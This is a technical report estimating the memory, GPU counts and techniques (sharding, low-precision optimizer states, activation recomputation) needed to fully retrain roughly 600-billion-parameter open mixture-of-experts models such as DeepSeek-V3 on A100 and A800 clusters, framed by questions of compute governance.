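# Full-Parameter and Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of 600-Billion-Parameter Open Models on A100 and A800 Clusters

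## Open models of 600 billion parameters, A100-era clusters, and what retraining means

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Other people can then run the model on their own machines and train it further. Since December 2024, developers have released several such models with around 600 billion parameters or somewhat more. The best known is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Retraining all of its parameters requires a cluster, which is a group of GPU servers connected by a fast network. GPUs are the processors that do most AI training. Many clusters now in use have the A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, or the A800, a nearly identical version for the Chinese market.

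Compute governance tries to oversee AI through the chips it needs, so it matters whether clusters of these older chips can retrain a model of this size, and how many servers that would take. Nvidia sold its A100s and A800s before any scheme for tracking chips existed, so no register shows who has them. If a few dozen servers are enough, a scheme that starts with newer chips will miss a good deal of retraining. If it takes thousands, few owners could do it, and they would be hard to overlook anyway.

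### The models

DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, and the two have the same architecture. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of 7,168 numbers. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE). 58 of these layers each have 256 small sub-networks, called routed experts, and a gating step picks 8 of them for each token. Each of the 58 layers also has one shared expert, which processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 37 billion parameters, called the active parameters.

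Routed experts hold 97% of the model's parameters. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, so 256 experts in each of 58 layers hold 654 billion. The attention, embeddings, shared experts and first three layers hold the other 17 billion. Each token uses nearly all of those 17 billion parameters and 8 of the 256 routed experts in each of those 58 layers, which add another 20 billion. This gives the 37 billion parameters per token that DeepSeek reports.

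Much of the difficulty of retraining such a model comes from the gap between its active and total parameters. Computation per token scales with the active parameters, so V3 needs about as much as an ordinary model of 37 billion parameters. But its memory use scales with the total, because different tokens go to different experts and a large batch of text will use practically all of them.

DeepSeek counts 685 billion parameters in V3's files, including 14 billion for a module that predicts one token further ahead. The module helps during training, and users can discard it afterwards. DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and released only FP8 weights. Willison (2024) measured the base model's repository at 687.9 GB, almost exactly one byte per parameter. The A100 and A800 have no units for FP8 arithmetic, so their owner would first run DeepSeek's script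 to convert the weights to BF16, a 16-bit format, and the files would grow to about 1.4 TB.

Developers still release models of this size. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA (2026) offers it in BF16, so A100 owners don't need to convert the weights. The model card lists the A100 among the supported architectures, but the smallest configurations it gives all use newer chips, such as 16 H100s. Its benchmark table also includes GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

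The largest open models have outgrown this class. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model up to then, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November. It is K3 after further training, so it also has 2.8 trillion parameters, the figure given on its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, rounds this to "3T-class". Memory for weights and the data structures needed to train them grows with total parameters, so at the same precision a model of this size would need about four times as much as V3.

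### What training keeps in memory

Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of text (the forward pass), and a loss function measures how far its predictions are from the desired ones. A backward pass then computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimizer, commonly AdamW, uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

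Training requires memory for more than the weights. Every weight being trained has a gradient, and the optimizer stores its own data. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and usually works with a 32-bit master copy of the weights, since many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. The memory they take depends largely on how much text the GPUs process at once, while the memory for the other items depends on the size of the model. For V3, DeepSeek kept the master weights and gradients in 32 bits but stored the running averages in BF16 to save memory. Even so, such a setup takes more than ten bytes per parameter, compared with one in the download.

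No single GPU has that much memory. Engineers therefore use sharding, which splits weights, gradients or optimizer states across GPUs so that none holds a full copy; ZeRO and FSDP are the common schemes. They may also use offloading, which keeps part of the data in a server's ordinary memory or on its disks. MoE models also allow expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts of each V3 layer over 64 GPUs in 8 servers, four per GPU. Expert parallelism adds traffic between GPUs, because each token must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts and the results sent back. This exchange is called all-to-all because every GPU in the group sends data to every other.

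### Kinds of retraining

In full-parameter fine-tuning every weight of the model may change. The cheaper alternative is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For one of V3's expert matrices, *W* has 7,168 × 2,048 entries, or 14.7 million. If *B* and *A* have an inner dimension (the rank) of 16, they have 16 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 147,456 entries in total, about 1% as many. Only these entries need gradients and optimizer states. The frozen weights still take up memory, but they can stay in a compact format. A cluster far too small for full-parameter training may therefore be able to train an adapter. For the same reason, a report that someone fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model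 on a handful of servers is not evidence about full-parameter training unless we know which method they used.

Developers also choose where the training examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The generation phase, called rollout, places different demands on a cluster. The model produces an answer one token at a time, so the GPUs tend to spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. After an update, the cluster also has to send the new weights to the GPUs that generate the answers.

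Developers often use both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on synthetic examples of code, mathematics, science and tool use, then trained it with RL on a similar range of tasks, running training and rollout on separate GPUs. In principle, either method can train an adapter or all of the model's parameters.

These later stages can take far less compute than the original training. DeepSeek reports that V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, of which SFT and RL together took 5,000. That is less than 0.2%, or about two and a half hours on the company's 2,048 GPUs. The figure somewhat understates the compute involved because it excludes preliminary research and experiments, as well as the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned part of its reasoning. Post-training can also be large. Moonshot AI attributes K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 to "substantially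 larger post-training compute" and RL across hundreds of domains. For a modest run, though, the first obstacle is more likely to be fitting the model in memory than finding the GPU-hours.

### The hardware

A node is one server, here with eight GPUs. Nvidia's own A100 server, the DGX A100, for example, has 2 TB of ordinary memory (1 TB in the version with 40 GB GPUs) and eight InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, each providing 200 gigabits per second for traffic with other nodes.

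Data thus moves over two networks. NVLink connects the GPUs inside a node through dedicated switch chips, and InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, connects the nodes. Nvidia's NVLink speed for the A100, 600 gigabytes per second, counts both directions, so a GPU can send 300. A 200-gigabit InfiniBand card sends data between nodes at 25 gigabytes per second, one twelfth as fast.

The table compares the A100 and A800 with three later chips. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA (2021) and the A800 figures from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023). The H100 figures come from an NVIDIA data sheet and SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The H800 figures, from Lenovo Press, are for the plug-in PCIe card; the SXM module in eight-GPU servers is faster, with an arithmetic rate close to the H100's. The H20 figures come from a trade-press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked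 H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Peak rates are in teraflops (TFLOPS), trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The table omits the doubled rates that data sheets often print, because they apply only when half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern, and ordinary training does not benefit from them.

| GPU | Memory | Memory bandwidth | BF16 peak | FP8 peak | NVLink (both directions) | Usual network cards per eight-GPU node |
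|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB (SXM) | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | no FP8 units | 600 GB/s | 8 × 200 Gb/s |
| A100 80 GB (SXM) | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | no FP8 units | 600 GB/s | 8 × 200 Gb/s |
| A800 80 GB (SXM) | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | no FP8 units | 400 GB/s | 8 × 200 Gb/s if built like a DGX A100 |
| H800 80 GB (PCIe) | 80 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 757 TFLOPS | 1,513 TFLOPS | 400 GB/s | 8 × 400 Gb/s in DeepSeek's SXM cluster |
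| H100 80 GB (SXM) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s | 8 × 400 Gb/s |
| H20 96 GB | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 148 TFLOPS | 296 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s | depends on the server maker |

The A100's peak arithmetic speed in BF16 is a bit under a third of the H100's BF16 peak and about a sixth of its FP8 peak. Real runs stay well below these peaks. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak that goes into the model's necessary computation, and a poor network can reduce it badly. The 80 GB A100 has as much memory as the H100, so a model that fits on a given number of H100s at 16-bit precision fits on the same number of A100s. The H20 is newer than the A100, but its BF16 peak is less than half the A100's, and even its FP8 peak is slightly below the A100's BF16 peak. Its strength is memory bandwidth, which helps with rollout.

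The speeds in the NVLink column vary largely because of US export policy. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined a very high arithmetic rate with a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. The A100 met both criteria, so Nvidia made the A800, an A100 with NVLink reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. Lenovo Press calls this the only difference. Lenovo offered the A800 in China, Hong Kong and Macau, where it did not offer the A100. Nvidia derived the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. In October 2023 the US government changed the rules so that slower links no longer exempted a chip, and Lenovo withdrew its A800 products the same month. Because the A800 was on open sale for only about a year, most A800 clusters date from 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which has a lower arithmetic rate but full-speed NVLink.

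The A800's slower links between GPUs are only a mild handicap for retraining a very large model, because the model has to be split across nodes, and the network between nodes is slower still. Each A800 can send 200 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in its node, eight times what a 200-gigabit network card carries. A node with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory. V3's FP8 files alone are larger than that, and its BF16 weights need more than twice the node's memory, before counting gradients.

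## Memory for weights, gradients and optimizer states

V3's 671 billion weights take 1.3 TB in BF16. Full-parameter training needs eight or nine times as much memory, mostly for optimizer states.

### What Adam stores for each parameter

AdamW is a variant of an older optimizer, Adam. Write $W_t$ for the weights at step $t$ and $G_t$ for their gradients. AdamW then computes, separately for each parameter:

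$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(G_t - M_{t-1})$$

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(G_t^2 - V_{t-1})$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda W_t\right)$$

$M$ is the running average of the gradient, and $V$ is the running average of its square. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The $\lambda$ term, which AdamW adds to Adam, pulls weights slightly towards zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat V_t}$ makes each parameter move by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whether its gradients are large or small. DeepSeek set $\beta_1$ to 0.9 and $\beta_2$ to 0.95 for V3, so $M$ mostly reflects the last ten steps and $V$ the last twenty.

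The optimizer also needs the 32-bit master copy because BF16 is too coarse to record small weight updates. BF16 keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so near 0.01, an ordinary size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a learning rate of 0.0000073 at the end of pretraining. Adding a step of that size to such a weight in BF16 would leave it unchanged after rounding. The master copy accumulates these steps, and the optimizer rounds it to BF16 for the next forward pass.

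| Item | Format | Bytes per parameter | For 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the forward and backward pass | BF16 | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Gradients | BF16 or 32-bit | 2 or 4 | 1.3 or 2.7 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Running average of its square | 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Total | | 16 or 18 | 10.7 or 12.1 TB |

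The 16-byte count goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced the sharding scheme of that name. The paper used the count to explain why GPT-2 would not train on a 32 GB GPU. The model's 1.5 billion parameters take only 3 GB as weights, but weights, gradients and optimizer states alone take 24 GB. The extra two bytes reflect later practice. Training software often adds up gradients over several small batches before it updates the weights, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's training library Megatron-LM keep this sum in 32 bits for numerical stability. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives figures for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model that also work out to 18 bytes per parameter. Some papers get other totals because they count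 different copies. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), for example, counts both 16-bit and 32-bit gradients, which makes 20 bytes.

At 16 to 18 bytes per parameter, V3's weights, gradients and optimizer states fill 135 to 151 GPUs of 80 GB (17 to 19 nodes) or 269 to 302 GPUs of 40 GB (34 to 38 nodes), not counting activations. Checkpoints, the saved states from which an interrupted run can resume, also take up disk space. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts a standard Adam checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter, which is 8 TB per checkpoint for V3.

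### Sharding

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and averages its gradients with those of the other GPUs. Adding GPUs therefore doesn't make it possible to train a larger model, because the model must still fit on a single GPU.

ZeRO removes the duplicates in stages. In stage 1, each GPU keeps the optimizer states for only a slice of the parameters, updates that slice and sends the new weights to the rest. Stage 2 splits the gradients in the same way. Stage 3 also splits the weights, so a GPU has to collect each layer's weights from the others shortly before using them and can drop them afterwards. FSDP, in its full form, works like stage 3. With $d$ data-parallel copies and 32-bit gradients, the bytes per parameter on each GPU are:

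| Scheme | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | With $d = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| No sharding | 18 | 18 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 6 + 12/*d* | 7.5 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2 + 16/*d* | 4 |
| ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP | 18/*d* | 2.25 |

NVIDIA gives the stage 1 formula for Megatron Core as 6 + 12/*d* bytes per parameter on each GPU, where *d* is the number of model copies, and as 6 + 8/*d* for a run with BF16 averages. Across the whole cluster, stage 1 uses 6*d* + 12 bytes per parameter, which is 60 bytes for eight copies. Only stage 3 keeps this total at 18 bytes. Stages 2 and 3 save more memory than stage 1, but stage 3 in particular adds traffic between GPUs.

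Training a very large model usually combines sharding with splitting the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. With expert parallelism, *d* can also differ between the experts and the other weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages, 64-way expert parallelism and ZeRO stage 1. Each stage had 128 GPUs, so it held two copies of each of its experts and 128 copies of its attention weights. With BF16 averages, Nvidia's formula gives about 13 GB per GPU for this layout. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule kept a second copy of the weights, which adds roughly 3 GB. A cluster with a tenth as many GPUs has much less memory for the same model.

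### Nvidia's figures for 256 GPUs

NVIDIA has published a memory breakdown for training V3 in BF16 on 256 GPUs, with four pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism. Each GPU holds 36.4 GB of weights and gradients, plus 32.1 GB of master weights and optimizer states. V3's dimensions allow a rough check of both numbers.

Each pipeline stage has 64 GPUs and about 15 of the model's layers. Each layer has 256 routed experts spread over the 64 GPUs, so each GPU holds four experts per layer. That makes 60 experts of 44 million parameters each, or 2.64 billion in total, and no other GPU has a copy of them (*d* = 1).

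All 64 GPUs of a stage hold the same copy of the other weights (*d* = 64). Most of these are in attention. V3 compresses its attention inputs through narrow intermediate vectors, and the attention matrices of one layer have about 187 million parameters in total, based on the sizes in DeepSeek's report. The shared expert and the gating step bring this to about 233 million per layer, or 3.5 billion for 15 layers. This estimate ignores the embeddings and the three layers without routed experts, which make the first and last stages somewhat different.

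Weights and gradients take 6 bytes per parameter on every GPU that has a copy:

$$6 \times (2.64 + 3.5)\ \text{billion} \approx 36.8\ \text{GB}$$

Master weights and averages take 12 bytes per parameter, divided by *d*:

$$12 \times 2.64\ \text{billion} + \frac{12}{64} \times 3.5\ \text{billion} \approx 32.3\ \text{GB}$$

Both results are within about 1% of Nvidia's figures, so the byte counts are accurate for this model. Nearly all of the optimizer memory is for the experts, and stage 1 cannot split it further because there is only one copy of the experts. More than half of the memory for weights and gradients, about 21 GB, goes to weights that 63 other GPUs also hold.

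The two entries add up to 68.5 GB, which leaves 11.5 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else. Full sharding would free more memory. Nvidia's library can combine FSDP with expert parallelism, which splits the attention and other shared weights across all the GPUs that would otherwise duplicate them. On the same 256 GPUs, 18 bytes per parameter would then come to about 49 GB per GPU.

The parallelism layout can also raise the number of GPUs needed above the minimum of 151. With 64-way expert parallelism, each pipeline stage needs a multiple of 64 GPUs, so the smallest cluster that holds 12.1 TB has 192 GPUs, or 24 nodes.

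### Smaller optimizer states

The easiest saving is to store the two averages in BF16, which cuts them from 8 bytes per parameter to 4 and the total from 18 to 14. The optimizer still calculates in 32 bits and rounds the results only for storage. DeepSeek did this for V3, a model of this size, and saw no loss of performance. NVIDIA estimates a saving of 10 to 12 GB per GPU in the 256-GPU layout above.

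Storing the two averages in 8 bits each takes 2 bytes per parameter and brings the total to 12. The original 8-bit Adam, as *Gefen* (2026) describes it, splits each tensor into blocks of 2,048 numbers. It stores the largest absolute value in each block and records the other numbers as 8-bit fractions of that maximum. A single outlier can push most of the block into a few of the 256 levels. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues use blocks of 32 and first apply a simple function that spreads the values more evenly, such as a square root for the average of squares. Training diverged when they left out this function.

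*FlashOptim* also saves memory on the master copy. The BF16 weights duplicate part of the information in the 32-bit ones, so the method stores the BF16 weight and an 8-bit correction, which together give about 24 bits of precision. With BF16 gradients, the total is 7 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 1 for the correction, 2 for the gradient and 2 for the averages (scale factors add about an eighth of a byte). Updating each weight as soon as its gradient is ready and then discarding the gradient would reduce the total to 5 bytes, but this doesn't work when gradients must be summed over several batches, as pipeline parallelism normally requires. In a full fine-tuning run of Llama-3.1-8B, *FlashOptim* lowered peak memory from 175 to 113 GiB with no measurable loss of quality. Llama-3.1-8B is about one eightieth the size of V3, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for BF16 averages.

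*Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) goes further by testing 4-bit averages, which take one byte per parameter for the pair, in full-parameter fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Another option is to drop the 32-bit master copy and use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close the neighbouring values are. This preserves small updates on average, even in BF16. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 8 bytes per parameter for this version of AdamW with BF16 averages and gradients. But the paper proposes a different update rule to make low-precision training more stable, so the 8-byte version is probably not a safe default.

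Adafactor, an older optimizer, stores fewer numbers for the average of squared gradients rather than storing each one less precisely. For a matrix, it keeps one statistic per row and one per column and estimates the individual entries from them. One of V3's expert matrices needs 7,168 + 2,048 = 9,216 numbers instead of 14.7 million. This removes practically all of the 4 bytes per parameter for that average, leaving 14 bytes per parameter. Adafactor can also run without the average of the gradient, which leaves 10.

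### Muon, and whether it suits models pretrained with Adam

Muon is a newer optimizer that keeps one average instead of two. It treats the gradient average of a weight matrix as a whole:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad M_t = P\Sigma Q^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} \approx W_t - \eta\,PQ^\top$$

The middle expression is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and their strengths (the entries of $\Sigma$). Muon drops the strengths, so the update is about equally strong in every direction. It approximates $PQ^\top$ with a series of matrix multiplications called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Adam usually still updates the embeddings and other parameters for which this makes little sense.

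Muon needs 14 bytes per parameter if it stores its single average in 32 bits. DeepSeek's own method, AdamW with BF16 averages, needs the same amount, so Muon saves memory over it only if Muon's average is also in BF16, which reduces the total to 12 bytes per parameter.

Muon needs whole matrices, but ZeRO and FSDP often split them across GPUs. This is less of a problem for experts, because expert parallelism can keep each one intact on a GPU. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a modified form of ZeRO that assigns whole matrices to GPUs and optimizes each expert independently. Muon's extra arithmetic may matter more in fine-tuning. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that the standard Newton–Schulz iteration takes 2% of the training time of Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters, at a batch size of 67 million tokens. The time per update doesn't depend on the batch size, so with a million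 tokens per batch and the same layout, the iteration would take longer than the forward and backward passes together.

Muon seems to work somewhat less well than Adam for fine-tuning a model that was pretrained with Adam, as V3 was. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, fine-tuned all weights of Llama 2-7B on separate tasks. On mathematics, Muon reached 57.4% and Adam 61.7%; the gap was about one point on code, and there was none on common-sense questions. They also pretrained two small models, one with each optimizer, and each fine-tuned better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They argue that the two optimizers produce differently structured weights, and that switching optimizers disturbs what the model has learned. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, also found AdamW consistently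 better for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW, though their models had at most 600 million parameters.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They compared the optimizers on six open models of up to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained with AdamW, and Muon had the higher average on five. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The clearest difference was on Llama 2-7B, which Qu and colleagues also used, where Muon scored 41.2 and AdamW 38.2. The two optimizers did about equally well in reinforcement learning on mathematics with models of up to 4 billion parameters.

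Both groups tuned the learning rates, so that alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, but the training data may. Qu and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, while Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture of instructions. Zhao and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning with Muon caused more forgetting of the pretraining data in their own 1.2-billion-parameter models. A narrow fine-tune of R1 looks more like Qu and colleagues' experiments, so it carries some risk. Reusing AdamW's settings would add to that risk. In full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's and that results got sharply worse above it.

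None of these experiments used a model close to 671 billion parameters. For V3 and R1, AdamW with its moving averages stored in BF16 is the safer way to reach 14 bytes per parameter. The mismatch does not arise with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained with Muon, or with Kimi K2, which Kimi Team trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

### Starting from FP8 or FP4 weights

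DeepSeek's FP8 files hold the 8-bit weights and a scale factor for each block of 128 by 128 weights. The conversion script multiplies each weight by its block's factor and stores the result in BF16. Rounding to BF16 changes a weight by at most about 0.4%, while the earlier rounding to FP8 could change it by up to about 6%. DeepSeek did not release its 32-bit master copy, so the conversion cannot restore the detail lost in FP8. A fine-tuner's master copy starts from the rounded values and gains precision only through new updates.

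The format in which the weights are downloaded has little effect on the memory needed for training. An A100 could keep the working weights in 8 bits and expand them to BF16 just before each multiplication, but that would save only one of the 14 to 18 bytes needed per parameter.

Download size is an even poorer guide to training memory when the weights are stored in four bits. The model card *Kimi K3* gives the format as MXFP4, in which 32 four-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale. If nearly all of the 2.8 trillion weights are in this format, they take about 1.5 TB, slightly more than V3 in BF16. Full-parameter training at 18 bytes per parameter would need 50 TB. A chip without 4-bit compute units can still store data in four bits. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used FP4 for activations and for traffic between experts in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, while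 the GPUs did the main calculations in FP8. On an A100, those calculations would have to be in BF16.

Moonshot AI produced K3's weights with quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding the weights to four bits so that the model learns to tolerate it. Fine-tuning K3 in plain BF16 and then rounding it back to four bits may reduce quality. Simulating the rounding during fine-tuning avoids this, but still requires the high-precision master copy of the weights.

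### Minimum numbers of GPUs

The table gives the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer states and the smallest number of 80 GB GPUs that can hold it. The model sizes are those of Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. All figures assume perfect sharding and leave no room for activations or communication buffers, so a real run needs more GPUs or has to move some data to the servers' main memory. Storing AdamW's moving averages in BF16 is the best-tested way to save memory. With it, a 671-billion-parameter model needs at least 15 nodes, V4-Pro 35 and K3 62.

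| Method | Bytes per parameter | 550 billion | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 32-bit averages and gradients | 18 | 9.9 TB, 124 GPUs | 12.1 TB, 151 GPUs | 28.8 TB, 360 GPUs | 50.4 TB, 630 GPUs |
| AdamW, 32-bit averages, BF16 gradients | 16 | 8.8 TB, 110 GPUs | 10.7 TB, 135 GPUs | 25.6 TB, 320 GPUs | 44.8 TB, 560 GPUs |
| AdamW with BF16 averages, or Muon or Adafactor with a 32-bit gradient average | 14 | 7.7 TB, 97 GPUs | 9.4 TB, 118 GPUs | 22.4 TB, 280 GPUs | 39.2 TB, 490 GPUs |
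| AdamW with 8-bit averages, or Muon with a BF16 average | 12 | 6.6 TB, 83 GPUs | 8.1 TB, 101 GPUs | 19.2 TB, 240 GPUs | 33.6 TB, 420 GPUs |
| Adafactor without a gradient average | 10 | 5.5 TB, 69 GPUs | 6.7 TB, 84 GPUs | 16.0 TB, 200 GPUs | 28.0 TB, 350 GPUs |
| AdamW with stochastic rounding, no master copy | 8 | 4.4 TB, 55 GPUs | 5.4 TB, 68 GPUs | 12.8 TB, 160 GPUs | 22.4 TB, 280 GPUs |
| *FlashOptim* AdamW, without scale factors | 7 | 3.9 TB, 49 GPUs | 4.7 TB, 59 GPUs | 11.2 TB, 140 GPUs | 19.6 TB, 245 GPUs |

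## Activation memory and the use of host memory

A GPU also has to hold activations, which for V3 can take more memory than everything else combined. In NVIDIA's 256-GPU example, activations take 131 GB per GPU, on top of 68.5 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer states. The total of 199.5 GB is about two and a half times the memory of an 80 GB A100. Users can close the gap by recomputing activations instead of storing them, or by moving data to host memory, which is the memory a server's CPUs use.

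### Why activations take so much memory

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $y = Wx$. If $L$ is the loss, the gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^\top$$

The GPU therefore has to keep $x$ until the backward pass gets back to that layer. Every token has its own $x$ in every layer, so activation memory grows with the number of tokens and with the depth of the model. One of V3's token vectors takes 14 KB in BF16, but each layer stores about 37 times as much per token, including queries, keys and values for the attention and the intermediate results of eight routed experts. Over 61 layers this comes to 32 MB per token. (This assumes that the 131 GB are for one sequence of 4,096 tokens per GPU, which fits the savings reported below.)

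Expert parallelism doesn't reduce activation memory per GPU. If each GPU processes 4,096 tokens and each token goes to eight experts, the experts on an average GPU receive 32,768 token vectors per layer. Spreading the experts over twice as many GPUs halves the number of experts on each, but the added GPUs process their own tokens, so each expert receives twice as many. Uneven routing can also temporarily put a GPU well above the average.

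Pipeline parallelism doesn't reduce activation memory much either. With four stages, each GPU holds only a quarter of the layers, but to keep all the stages busy, the first stage has to start about four batches before the first batch returns for its backward pass. It then stores activations from four batches for a quarter of the layers, which takes as much memory as storing them from one batch for all the layers.

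### Fitting activations on an 80 GB GPU

The cheapest saving comes from reordering the arithmetic in the experts. V3 multiplies each expert's output by a routing weight $p_i$ and adds up the results. In the usual order, the gradient for $p_i$ depends on the expert's output, so the GPU has to store that output. NVIDIA's library applies the routing weight before the expert's last matrix instead:

$$\sum_i p_i\,W_2^{(i)}\phi\!\left(W_1^{(i)}x\right) = \sum_i W_2^{(i)}\left(p_i\,\phi\!\left(W_1^{(i)}x\right)\right)$$

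The result is the same because the experts have no bias terms. The gradient for $p_i$ now depends only on $\phi(W_1^{(i)}x)$, which the GPU can rebuild from a value it already stores. This saves 26.3 GB per GPU with no extra overhead. V3's dimensions give nearly the same figure, since storing eight output vectors per token for 4,096 tokens in each of 58 layers takes 27 GB.

Selective recomputation saves another 42.4 GB. The GPU discards activations that use a lot of memory but take little time to calculate, then recalculates them in the backward pass. Most of the saving, 30.4 GB, comes from attention, where the GPU can keep V3's compressed inputs and rebuild the much larger queries, keys and values from them. Normalization layers save 8.2 GB and the experts' activation functions 3.8 GB. According to NVIDIA, recomputation adds less than 5% to the computation.

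FP8 training saves about 16 GB more because the GPU stores the inputs of many linear layers in 8 bits. An A100 could also store these inputs in 8 bits and expand them before use, but because it lacks FP8 units, this would require extra conversion steps and custom software.

| Measure | Saving per GPU | Activations left | Total per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 131.0 GB | 199.5 GB |
| Reordered expert arithmetic | 26.3 GB | 104.7 GB | 173.2 GB |
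| Selective recomputation | 42.4 GB | 62.3 GB | 130.8 GB |
| FP8 storage (not native on the A100) | about 16 GB | about 46 GB | about 115 GB |

Even with all three measures, the total is well above 80 GB. Without FP8, 62.3 GB of activations would have to fit in the 11.5 GB that weights, gradients and optimizer states leave free.

Full recomputation can make the activations fit in GPU memory. The GPU stores only each layer's input and repeats the layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. *ZeRO-Infinity* gives the memory for the stored inputs as 2 bytes × tokens × vector length × number of layers, which is 3.6 GB for 4,096 tokens in V3. The GPU also needs roughly 2 GB for the full activations of the layer it is recomputing. The total of 5 to 6 GB leaves about 6 GB for communication buffers and uneven routing. Storing Adam's averages in BF16 would free more memory.

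The forward pass takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and the backward pass about 4. Repeating the forward pass to recompute activations raises the total from 6 to 8, or by a third. In an MoE model, it also repeats the all-to-all exchange that sends tokens to their experts. On a cluster with slow links between nodes, this extra communication may add more time than the extra computation.

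The GPU can also send activations to host memory during the forward pass and fetch them back just before the backward pass needs them. NVIDIA did this with selected activations in a V3 run on newer GPUs, which cut memory use from 169 to 151 GB per GPU but also reduced speed by 1.6%. Moving layer inputs takes particularly little bandwidth. With full recomputation, V3 does about 170,000 operations for every byte of layer input moved to host memory and back, so an A100 doing 100 trillion operations per second would need only about 0.6 GB/s for this traffic.

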